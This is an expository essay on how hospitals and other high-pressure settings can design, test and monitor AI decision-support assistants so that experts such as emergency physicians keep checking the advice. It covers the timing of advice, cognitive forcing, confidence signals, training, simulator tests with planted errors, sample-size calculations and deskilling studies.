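An assistant that answers only on request takes none of the physician's time when she doesn't need it, and it doesn't influence her first assessment of the patient. But she has to know when to ask, and if an aortic tear looks exactly like a heart attack, she has no reason to ask.

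The pilot's request also affects the answer, and a stricter request can sound safer but produce a more dangerous plan. On the Cheyenne flight, a pilot who asked for no turbulence and no rain got the more dangerous eastern route, while a pilot who allowed a little of each got the better western route.

A hospital can have one action always trigger the assistant, such as ordering anti-clotting drugs for chest pain, so that the check doesn't depend on the physician having doubts. She forms her own view and works without interruption until then, and the assistant appears at the last moment when it can still prevent harm. This rule wouldn't help a fire commander, who gives his orders by radio, unless somebody entered them into the system.

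### From a recommendation to organised information

The simplest output is a recommendation, such as "Probable heart attack: give both antiplatelet drugs." The physician can read it in two seconds. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 emergency physicians and surgeons before designing their trauma display, most thought it should show the recommended intervention. After the experiment, participants were sharply divided. Some liked being able to check their decision against a recommendation, and others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

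A recommendation alone gives a physician nothing to check. In the icing experiment with pilots, wrong information did more harm when presented as a command than as a description. Adding a condition might help, as in "Give both drugs unless the pain was worst in the first second or has moved to the back." The condition takes a few more seconds to read, but it tells the physician what to ask. No experiment has tested whether hurried physicians read such conditions.

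Organised information leaves the diagnosis to her. For the same patient, it might read: "Sudden chest pain at 18:10. Heart tracing normal. Right arm 142/85. Left arm not measured. Movement of pain not recorded." The last two items are the most useful because they show what is missing, and a summary that leaves them out will look complete.

On the trauma displays, information with recommendations clearly improved decisions, but organised information alone did not. Information without recommendations may still be better for building skill. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which lay people making nutrition decisions learnt more from an AI's explanations alone than with no AI, while people who received recommendations after deciding learnt nothing extra. This matters to hospitals, whose staff must be able to work when the system is down, but nobody has shown that the result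 holds for experienced doctors.

### Setting out evidence for and against each diagnosis

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach, evaluative AI, in which the machine helps a person test hypotheses and leaves the choice between them to her. For the chest-pain patient, it would list a heart attack, a torn aorta and perhaps a clot in the lung, with the findings for and against each. It would do the same for any hypothesis the physician added.

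This form shows her that a torn aorta is possible before she has any reason to suspect one, but the way it presents the evidence can still mislead her. Matching blood pressures in the two arms barely lower the odds of a tear, while a negative D-dimer in a patient with a low risk score rules one out. If both appear as single lines under "against", the weak finding looks as strong as the decisive one. Listing three diagnoses in equal columns also hides how much more common heart attacks are than tears. The display therefore needs to show how common each diagnosis is and how much each finding changes its odds, but the assistant may not have reliable figures for either.

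A list of three diagnoses with three findings each also takes too long to read while a nurse stands ready with the drug. An assistant could cut this to the two diagnoses whose treatments conflict and the one finding that would best distinguish them. The physician would then read a single question about how the pain began.

The comparison table in the trial by Everett and colleagues included short notes on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Both groups could see the table, but it appeared automatically only for the doctor-first group, so the trial cannot show how much the table contributed. The two groups also scored almost the same on listing the evidence for and against their diagnoses.

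### Criticising the expert's own plan

A critiquing system looks for faults in what the expert plans to do. The approach is older than language models, and Guerlain and colleagues studied it with blood-bank staff. In the chest-pain case, the physician orders the drugs for a suspected heart attack and the assistant responds: "This assumes the aorta is intact. Nobody has recorded how the pain began." She keeps her own view of the case and her plan, and reads only about the part that could be wrong.

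Critiquing an expert's plan fits the recognition-primed decision model because the critique adds to her own test of the plan instead of replacing the recognition that led to it. A critique also reaches confident physicians who would never have asked for help.

However, a critique is useful only if the model will contradict the clinician. Since GPT-4's second opinions often repeated the clinician's list, a critique based on her own words may find small faults in the drug dose but accept the diagnosis. This is another reason for the model to analyse the findings before it is given her plan. GPT-4 also made simpler errors. In 10% of the doctor-first cases, it left out the comparison that Everett and colleagues had instructed it to produce. One physician in the AI-first group had to correct it when it described a patient's temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as a fever.

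If the assistant criticises only plans it considers faulty, physicians will come to read its silence as approval, which leads to omission errors. But if it comments on every plan, they will soon stop reading the comments. A fixed line listing what the assistant examined and what information it lacked might make physicians less likely to mistake silence for approval, but slightly more likely to stop reading.

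### Supporting the work as it unfolds

The last form, process-oriented support, gives help throughout the task. Zhang and colleagues developed the idea in work with pilots. As Mastrianni and colleagues describe it, the system brings together information as the person works and makes any recommendation near the end, to confirm or challenge what the person already thinks. They suggest that their own trauma displays worked partly this way, since the findings appeared as the voice reported them. Some participants said they used the display to spot abnormal values and check their logic.

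With the chest-pain patient, such an assistant would add each result as it arrived and compare it with what a heart attack should produce. After the second heart tracing, it might show "No change after 40 minutes of severe pain." She would then read a little at a time throughout the visit instead of a full page when she has to decide.

The physician has to glance at the display while she examines and talks to the patient, which takes attention away from his face and voice. The assistant also has to choose which expectations to track. If it tracks only those of a heart attack, it frames the case as a heart attack without stating a diagnosis, and she may gradually adopt that view without a clear moment to object. Asking her to enter a working diagnosis early would create that moment and give the assistant something to compare the results with.

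### Matching the design to the decision

The table combines the two choices. Cells marked E rest at least partly on an experiment with experts and name the group. Cells marked I are inferences, including those from experiments with lay people. An E does not mean that experts did best with that arrangement. Physicians, for example, did better with AI than with ordinary references whichever order they used.

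| Time to act | Cost of a wrong action | Reversible? | Can the expert verify the output in time? | When to show it | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Any | Either | No | Not at all (I) | At most, an alarm on one measurement agreed in advance (I) |
| 10–60 seconds | Low | Yes | Yes, by watching the result | Before she commits (I) | A recommendation and the sign that it is failing (I) |
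| 10–60 seconds | High | No | Yes, with one quick check | When she states or orders her plan (I) | A one-line critique that names the check (I) |
| 10–60 seconds | High | No | No | As findings arrive, with any recommendation last (E: trauma staff) | Organised findings, then a recommendation (E: trauma staff) |
| Several minutes | Low | Yes | Either | Before she commits (E: physicians) | A short list of diagnoses and next steps (E: physicians) |
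| Several minutes | High | No | Yes | After she records her own view (E that it helps: physicians; I that it is safer than going first) | A critique with evidence for and against (E: physicians, as part of a package) |
| Several minutes | High | No | No | After she drafts her own plan (E, but weak: pilots) | Findings and gaps, with no command (E: pilots) |

The chest-pain case starts in the sixth row, because the physician can usually spare a few minutes to ask how the pain began and to measure blood pressure in the second arm. It moves to the third row once the nurse has the drug ready. A hospital could handle both situations by having the assistant show the physician the findings and gaps when the patient arrives, withhold its diagnosis until she has entered hers, and show a one-line critique when she orders the drug.

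The sixth row goes against one result from the physicians' trial, in which the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. That choice puts the rare patient whom the wrong drug could kill ahead of the average score. A hospital could reasonably let the assistant speak first if it has measured the error rate on patients with tears and found that the assistant almost never mistakes a tear for a heart attack.

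## Adding prompts, training and team roles that preserve checking

A well-timed critique doesn't help if the physician clicks past it. A hospital can add prompts that make her stop, train her to expect errors, or assign part of the checking to someone else in the room. All of these take time, and few have been tested on experts under time pressure.

### Making people stop before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement to make the person think. Medicine already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.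 In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

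Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy lost to wrong advice, but overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people using the forcing designs scored about five points lower when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%). They may simply have become more sceptical of all its advice. At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. This estimate is rough, and a hospital could still want forcing with a more accurate AI if a wrong drug does far more harm than a missed correction.

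The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so there is no good evidence that a 30-second wait works better than a click. The wait would also use up a third of a 90-second decision. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which matters because a physician who resents a prompt will learn to get through it without thinking.

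Later experiments changed what people had to think about. In the two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest, which made them rely less on wrong suggestions in route-finding puzzles and proofreading. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed reduced it less, and combining the two kinds brought no further benefit. Users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so staff preferences are a poor guide to which prompt to use. For the chest-pain patient, clinicians could be asked what supports the assumption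 that the aorta is intact.

Delaying access to AI may be harmful in an emergency. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when they had enough time.

Prompts can also fail by sending people back to the assistant. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests that some heavily reliant users sensed an error in the model's answer but did not look for outside evidence. One talked the disagreement over with the model and changed their mind as a result. A useful prompt therefore names something to ask the patient or look up in the original record.

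### A traffic light beside each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues tested a lighter prompt on 72 physicians with AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some physicians, chosen at random, also saw two additions, which the trial's registry entry describes in detail.

The first was an accuracy anchor, a figure at the top of the panel showing how often ChatGPT is right on standard medical tests, meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation had a confidence rating and a coloured light. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three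 were completely confident.

Physicians with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders did not know which group each physician was in. Qazi and colleagues posted the result as a preprint in June 2026. It still needs peer review and replication, but it is the most direct evidence that a small change to the screen can help physicians whose AI is sometimes wrong.

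The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors. If all of it did, physicians gained about 15 points on the three cases with errors. The trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light. Glancing at the light takes only a second or two, but the registry entry by Qazi and colleagues lists a planned time of about 75 minutes for the six cases. Even if the light helps physicians who can then think for five minutes, it may not help those who have only 30 seconds.

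The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 helped rate recommendations that it had written and the researchers had then altered. A model can probably spot an inserted flaw more easily than one of its own mistakes.

Another weakness of the colour rule is that different sets of ratings can give the same orange light. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, for example, ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% give orange, and so do three ratings of 91%. If most recommendations are orange, physicians will soon stop noticing the colour.

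### When the confidence signal is wrong

People seldom notice when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants recognised when an AI was overconfident, and 29% recognised when it was underconfident. Participants with an overconfident AI misused its advice at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for those with a well-calibrated AI.

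Accurate signals have drawbacks too. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence followed wrong advice less often but also rejected good advice more often. When the person and the AI were both confident in wrong answers, people found it extremely hard to reach the right one. That could easily happen with a torn aorta. If the triage note leaves out that the pain moved to the back, the physician may be sure it is a heart attack, and three models given the same note may all produce the same diagnosis.

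Asking physicians to judge for themselves how much to trust the AI does not seem to solve this. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who did so were no more accurate than those who did not, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

A simple calculation shows how many errors a light has to flag to be useful. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a physician without a light checks 60% of its recommendations. With a light, she checks 90% of the recommendations marked red and 30% of the rest. If every check of a wrong recommendation exposes the error, she catches six errors on average without the light. With the light, she catches 7.8 if it turns red for eight of the ten errors, but only 4.8 if it turns red for three. It has to turn red for more than five of the errors for her to catch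 more than she would without it.

The hospital has to apply this test separately to its most dangerous errors. A light could flag eight errors in ten overall and still miss every torn aorta, which would cut checking for tears from 60% to 30%. Removing the green light would take away the most explicit reassurance, but physicians would probably come to read the absence of red as reassurance too. A few checks should therefore stay compulsory whatever the light shows.

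### Warnings and practice with errors

The easiest training to give is a warning that the system makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two messages on people choosing between job applicants with an AI's help. Participants told about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. Participants made their choices soon after the warning, so this is weak evidence about how a warning would affect a physician after many shifts with an assistant.

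General courses on AI are not enough either. In the earlier trial by Qazi's team, planted errors still misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training.

Practice in catching errors has better support, though the evidence comes from older kinds of automation. Kupfer and colleagues review process-control studies in which trainees experienced the aid's failures and later relied on it less. However, trainees may learn to distrust everything the aid produces, or to catch only the kind of error they practised. For example, someone who has practised only on absurd drug doses may not notice when a summary leaves out a symptom.

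A hospital could run a short simulator session in which most of the assistant's answers are right, but one contains a false statement and another omits something the patient will reveal if asked. Trainers should score staff on both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. The session takes staff away from their shifts but adds no time to decisions. Teachers have started to build such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students with a lecture and a chatbot exercise, and notes that training at this stage has had little evaluation.

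### Teaching people to question their own assessment

Training can also target the physician's own reasoning, for example by teaching her about common biases and how to interrupt them. In a controlled trial that Sherbino and colleagues reported in 2014, medical students who learned these cognitive forcing strategies made no fewer diagnostic errors on computer-based cases, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. One likely reason is that a student has to suspect she is anchoring before she can correct for it, and she must also know enough medicine to think of another diagnosis.

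Other studies have had mixed results. The same review describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals with debiasing training made fewer errors diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a control group. But the study's five cases had common biases built into them, which may have made the lesson unusually easy to apply. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes a study of dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct residents' diagnoses that had come to mind too easily.

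O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, combined a short lesson with a compulsory checklist. The checklist, SLOW, was named for its four prompts: are you sure, what is lacking, what if the opposite is true, and what is the worst case? Doctors and a few students worked through ten cases designed to mislead them. Those with the checklist got 2.8 right on average and those without it 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The checklist group spent only about 11 seconds more per case (1,472 seconds in total, against 1,359), and the researchers suspect that some people clicked through without thinking. About three-quarters of the people who began the trial did not give usable answers, so the trial could have missed a real benefit.

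The researchers also asked 20 doctors and students to think aloud. Participants tended to frame a case as soon as they recognised a pattern, and a wrong frame always led to an error. SLOW helped many of those who used it to reframe the case. Considering the opposite made their plans safer, though it did not always lead them to the right diagnosis. A safer plan could be enough for the emergency physician, because she can withhold a dangerous drug before she knows what is wrong.

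Knowledge of the field also seems to matter. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* found that experienced physicians improved on kidney cases when they analysed their initial hypotheses, although about a third of their final diagnoses were still wrong. Every participant used some reasoning strategy, so part of the improvement may have come just from looking at the cases again.

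Cohen, Freeman and Thompson taught naval officers the quick test and the search for gaps, conflicts and unreliable assumptions that follows it. In one exercise, an officer has to imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown the assessment to be wrong, and explain how that could be. Cohen and colleagues reported that trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations. These are gains in the kind of checking a hospital wants to preserve, but the officers had no conversational assistant.

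The crystal-ball question ("He isn't having a heart attack. What else is it?") takes a physician perhaps five seconds, but it works only if she remembers to ask it.

### Keeping one person's view independent

A second person does not automatically provide another check. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. If both crew members look at the same aid, its error can mislead both. People can also mislead one another without a machine, as happened when the muscular explanation for the 54-year-old man's pain passed through four members of staff.

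The second person therefore needs a separate source of information. One team member could work with the assistant while another talks to the patient and gives her own opinion before seeing or hearing the assistant's answer. Airlines already have one pilot fly while the other monitors, and the leader of a resuscitation team often stands back from hands-on tasks. A hospital that divided work this way would be relying on these precedents, because experiments with conversational assistants have mostly tested one person at a time.

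This takes about ten seconds of talking if both people are already in the room. It fails if the second person overhears the diagnosis first or is too junior to contradict a physician, or if the night shift has nobody to spare. Amoei and colleagues propose sending disagreements between a clinician and a model to an independent second clinician. That works if the decision can wait ten minutes, but a physician with 90 seconds has to ask whoever is beside her.

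A stated trigger for stopping makes it easier for a junior colleague to speak up. For example, a team might agree before the shift that if a patient's pain was worst in the first second or has moved to the back, nobody gives anti-clotting drugs until the physician has reconsidered the diagnosis. A nurse can then invoke the rule without claiming that the diagnosis is wrong, an option the captain on the roof of the burning plastics factory didn't have.

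The trigger must not go off too often. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 patients about to receive the drugs have a torn aorta, and the trigger catches 4 of them but also stops treatment for 10% of the others. The team would then stop about 104 times to find four tears, or 26 times per tear. That may be acceptable if each stop takes two minutes. If every stop requires a scan, staff will soon look for reasons to ignore the rule.

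Amoei and colleagues also want named people to have the power to pause the AI tool after a safety signal. The bedside trigger protects the patient whose drug is ready, and pausing the tool would extend protection to later patients.

### Fitting a check into 90 seconds

Suppose the physician has 90 seconds from first seeing her patient to giving or withholding the drugs, and the nurse has not read the assistant's summary. The times below are illustrative, and a hospital would have to replace them with its own.

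| Seconds | Physician | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Looks at the patient and the heart tracing | Attaches the monitor |
| 20–40 | Reads the assistant's list of findings and gaps | Watches the patient |
| 40–45 | Says "heart attack" and orders the drugs | Hears the order |
| 45–60 | Listens to the patient's answer | Asks how the pain began and whether it has moved |
| 60–65 | Imagines giving the drugs to a patient with a torn aorta | Fetches the drugs |
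| 65–85 | Asks about allergies and bleeding | Prepares the drugs |
| 85–90 | Confirms the order or stops it | Gives the drugs or puts them away |

If there is time for only one check of the diagnosis, it should be the nurse's question. It takes about 15 seconds, needs no equipment and can reveal information that neither the physician nor the assistant has. Measuring blood pressure in both arms would take the whole 90 seconds. A forced 30-second wait adds no information about the patient, and typing a reason for the order mostly records what the physician already believes.

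The nurse asks the question whenever anti-clotting drugs are ordered, so the check doesn't depend on anyone feeling suspicious. She asks before she starts preparing the drugs, because talking while measuring a dose can lead to a different mistake. If the patient says the pain was worst in the first second or has moved to his back, she stops and the physician arranges an urgent scan. The 90-second limit then no longer applies, because it was based on the diagnosis of a heart attack.

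A physician working alone has to ask the question herself before ordering the drugs. If she is running late, she should skip the assistant's summary to save 20 seconds, but still ask the question.

A fire commander can check the assistant's account of where the fire is after he has started acting on it. Once water reaches the apparent source of the smoke, an officer outside who has not heard that account watches the smoke and radios the commander if it is still dark after 60 seconds. The commander can keep working during the check, so it takes almost none of his time, but it fails if nobody can see the smoke clearly.

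## Testing an assistant with planted errors and monitoring it in use

A hospital that has chosen a careful design, trained its staff and given the nurse a question to ask may still not know whether anyone will ask it when the assistant is wrong. It can find out in a simulator by planting errors in some of the assistant's answers and watching what the staff do. Planted errors belong only in a simulator, because one in live use could kill a patient. Once the assistant is on the wards, the hospital has to rely on weaker evidence from ordinary shifts.

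### Building the cases

The designers start from the hospital's list of checks. For each important check, they write a case in which that check, and preferably no other, exposes the assistant's error. To test whether physicians ask how the pain began, they have an actor play a patient whose pain was worst in the first second and who mentions this only if asked. The physician must be able to catch the error before the deadline. If no evidence available to her contradicts the assistant, following it is reasonable, and the case doesn't measure how well she checks.

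The test needs four kinds of case, in random order. The examples here are illustrative.

| Kind of case | What the assistant shows | What is true | What the physician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | "Probable heart attack" | The patient is having a heart attack | Treat him without undue delay |
| Wrong answer | "No drug allergies" | The original note records an allergy to aspirin | Open the note or ask the patient |
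| Wrong frame, correct facts | Accurate findings under the heading "Probable heart attack" | The patient has a torn aorta, and his pain has moved to his back | Ask how the pain began and whether it has moved |
| Silence where a warning was due | No comment when she orders anti-clotting drugs | The patient has a torn aorta, and the ambulance note mentions back pain | Read the note or ask the patient |

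The most important error to plant in a conversational assistant is framing a case around the wrong disease, because a physician could verify every finding the assistant lists and still treat the wrong disease. A missing warning can mislead her only if she has come to expect warnings, so a few earlier test cases should include a correct warning.

Most cases should contain correct advice, because frequent errors make physicians suspicious. Four planted errors in 20 cases is still far more than a hospital would tolerate in use, but at one error in 50 cases, each physician would have to work through 200 cases to encounter four. A reasonable compromise is to report results separately for the first planted error each physician encounters, when they have the least reason to expect one.

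The best errors to plant are the assistant's own, which the hospital can collect by running it on past patients whose diagnosis a scan later confirmed. Where the right decision is a matter of judgement, experts should write the answer key before they see the assistant's output. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 20 chief physicians wrote the requirements for 40 lung cancer cases without seeing any answers from the AI or from the physicians in the study.

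### Running the test

The deadline should come from an event in the case, as it does on a shift. For example, the nurse arrives with the drugs after 90 seconds and asks whether to give them. A countdown clock would be less realistic, since the department doesn't have one. A hospital that only wants to know whether to introduce the assistant can give every case a deadline. To learn whether time pressure itself weakens checking, it would also have to run cases without one.

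A comparison group works through the same cases with the same notes and reference sources but no assistant, to show which errors physicians would have made anyway. A third group with an ordinary search tool is worth adding if the hospital can afford one. In the lung cancer study, physicians' treatment plans scored 12.9 points higher out of 100 on the panel's requirements with the AI than without it. A plain search of the same knowledge base accounted for 7.7 of those points, so more than half of the benefit came without the AI's reasoning.

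Observers record each physician's checks as well as her answers. They note what she asked, opened or measured, when she did it, and whether she did it before ordering the drugs. Two people should score each recording separately, with the assistant's screen hidden so that they are less likely to know which group the physician is in. To measure adoption and resistance rates as well, the hospital can ask physicians for a first answer, but it should do so only if the assistant will also work that way in use.

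In the debriefing, before mentioning the planted errors, an interviewer asks the physician what she thought was wrong with each patient, what she expected to happen and what would have changed her mind. Her account may be wrong, as the airline pilots' memories of fire signs were, so the interviewer compares it with the recording. But she can also explain things the recording doesn't show, for example that she noticed an error but thought the exercise required her to follow the assistant. The interviewer then tells her which errors were planted, so that she doesn't leave with a false idea of how the assistant behaves, and asks her not to tell colleagues until the test is over.

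### Working out how many experts to test

Suppose physicians without the assistant make the right decision in 80% of the planted-error cases, and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 60% among those who receive the wrong advice. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The number of decisions needed in each group is then

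*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79.

This assumes 79 independent decisions per group, which would normally mean 79 physicians with one planted error each. Giving each physician four errors reduces the number of physicians needed, but decisions by the same physician tend to be similar because some physicians check more carefully than others. If the correlation between decisions by the same physician is 0.2, the hospital has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. It then needs about 126 decisions per group, which at four each means 32 physicians per group, or 64 in all.

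Field trials also need this multiplier, which is called the design effect. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) used a value of 1.5 to plan a Kenyan trial in which each clinician saw about 90 patients.

The hospital can only guess the correlation until it has run a pilot. If the correlation were 0.5, the hospital would need 50 physicians per group. Planting more errors per physician has limited benefit. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the hospital would still need 23 physicians per group, and it would need at least 16 however many errors it planted. Ten errors would also make the physicians much more suspicious.

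Having every physician work both with and without the assistant, on different cases, could cut the total from 64 physicians to fewer than 20, if those who do well in one condition also tend to do well in the other. Wang and colleagues used this kind of design with 250 physicians, who each did three cases unaided, three with the search tool and three with the AI. But with planted errors, a physician who catches one may be warier in every later case, including the unaided ones.

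The calculation also assumes the planted errors are representative of the errors that matter. If all the physicians see the same four, the result applies only to those four. The designers should write a dozen or more and give different physicians different sets. If the hospital is mainly worried about wrong frames, all 126 decisions should involve wrong frames, because 126 decisions split among three kinds of error are too few to measure any one kind.

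### When nobody makes the mistake

The most dangerous error may produce no failures in a test, but that doesn't show the danger is negligible. Suppose 32 physicians each see one patient with a torn aorta, and none gives the patient anti-clotting drugs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is still about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is close to *e*^−3, or 0.05. A run of *n* successes therefore leaves open a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 32 physicians, that is about 9%.

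It would take about 300 independent trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000. Repeated trials with the same people provide less information. With the design effect of 1.6, 128 decisions by 32 physicians are equivalent to about 80 independent ones, so even no failures would rule out only rates above roughly 4%. No hospital can prove by simulation alone that its staff will almost never give the wrong drug, which is a good reason to keep the nurse's question compulsory however well the test goes.

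### Setting the rules before seeing the results

The hospital should write down beforehand which results would lead it to accept the assistant, redesign it or reject it. "No significant difference" is a bad rule for acceptance because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Even if both groups of 32 physicians made the right decision 80% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would run from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 12.

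A better rule specifies the largest loss the hospital would tolerate and requires the interval to exclude it. Ruling out a fall of more than 10 points would take about 100 physicians per group if the assistant made no difference. Few departments have that many, so hospitals would have to pool their tests or make the supplier pay for one. The rules should also cover the checks, for instance by requiring that physicians with the assistant ask how the pain began nearly as often as those without it. They should also limit delay in treating real heart attacks, or the hospital could approve a design that makes everyone check too much.

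Rules for stopping early matter more once real patients are involved. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial, but Agweyu and colleagues set no rule for stopping early on evidence of benefit. A hospital running a pilot could list events that would lead it to pause the assistant at once, such as an invented test result being used in a treatment decision. To monitor trends, the hospital should set in advance the dates on which it will analyze the data. If it analyzes the data five times and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

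An approval applies only to the version the hospital tested. Agweyu and colleagues tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o with a particular set of instructions, and they describe their results as a benchmark for that time. A supplier can replace a model overnight, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of a change and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

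The hospital does not have to repeat the full test with physicians each time the assistant changes. It can keep a private set of cases and test every new version on them automatically, including after any change to the instructions, the display or the patient data that the assistant receives. If the new version makes the same few errors in similar wording, the earlier results with physicians probably still hold. If it makes new kinds of error or its wording changes, the hospital needs at least a small new test with physicians, because they may not catch the new errors as well as the old ones.

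### What acceptance and override logs can show

Once an assistant is in use, the easiest data to collect are how often staff accept its advice and how often they override it. Neither rate shows whether staff check the advice. A physician who accepts 95% of the advice may have verified all of it or read none of it. One who overrides a third may be catching errors or dismissing messages that interrupt her work. If overrides fall over a year, the assistant may have improved or staff may have stopped checking.

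The Kenyan trial shows that clinicians' acceptance of advice can differ widely from good judgement. Its assistant read what clinicians typed into the patient's record and automatically showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a critical concern about the care they had recorded. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% of the assistant's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

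The reviewers considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases, so a manager who saw only that clinicians responded to 77% of the alerts might be wrongly reassured. Even if every decision to ignore an alert was unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least partly. Since the reviewers judged only 42 outputs unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, the most common fault was probably following only part of good advice.

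Logs become useful when someone reviews a sample of the cases. Each month, a hospital could pick 50 accepted and 50 overridden recommendations at random and ask two clinicians who don't know what the physician did whether the assistant was right. This gives a rough idea of whether staff override the right recommendations. But if the assistant drafts the notes, it can make this evidence unreliable. For example, the record may state that a patient's pain did not move to the back when nobody asked. To find out whether physicians still ask, someone has to watch a few shifts or ask the patients afterwards.

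### Whether experts can still work without it

Staff will sometimes have to work without the assistant, and people who can still do the task themselves catch its errors more easily. Sánchez concludes that researchers should measure clinicians' performance directly, both with and without AI. The best evidence on whether unaided skill declines comes from colonoscopy studies, whose results conflict.

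The Polish figures mentioned earlier come from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference could be due to chance.

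The fall in detection may have causes other than loss of skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Either their skill fell so far that the AI could not make up for it, or something else lowered detection both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

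The Norwegian study found no clear decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
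|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it does not exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths, where the Polish decline may have been concentrated.

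The studies also differ in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, hospitals should test staff while they are still using the assistant, because a test after a long break will miss the problem.

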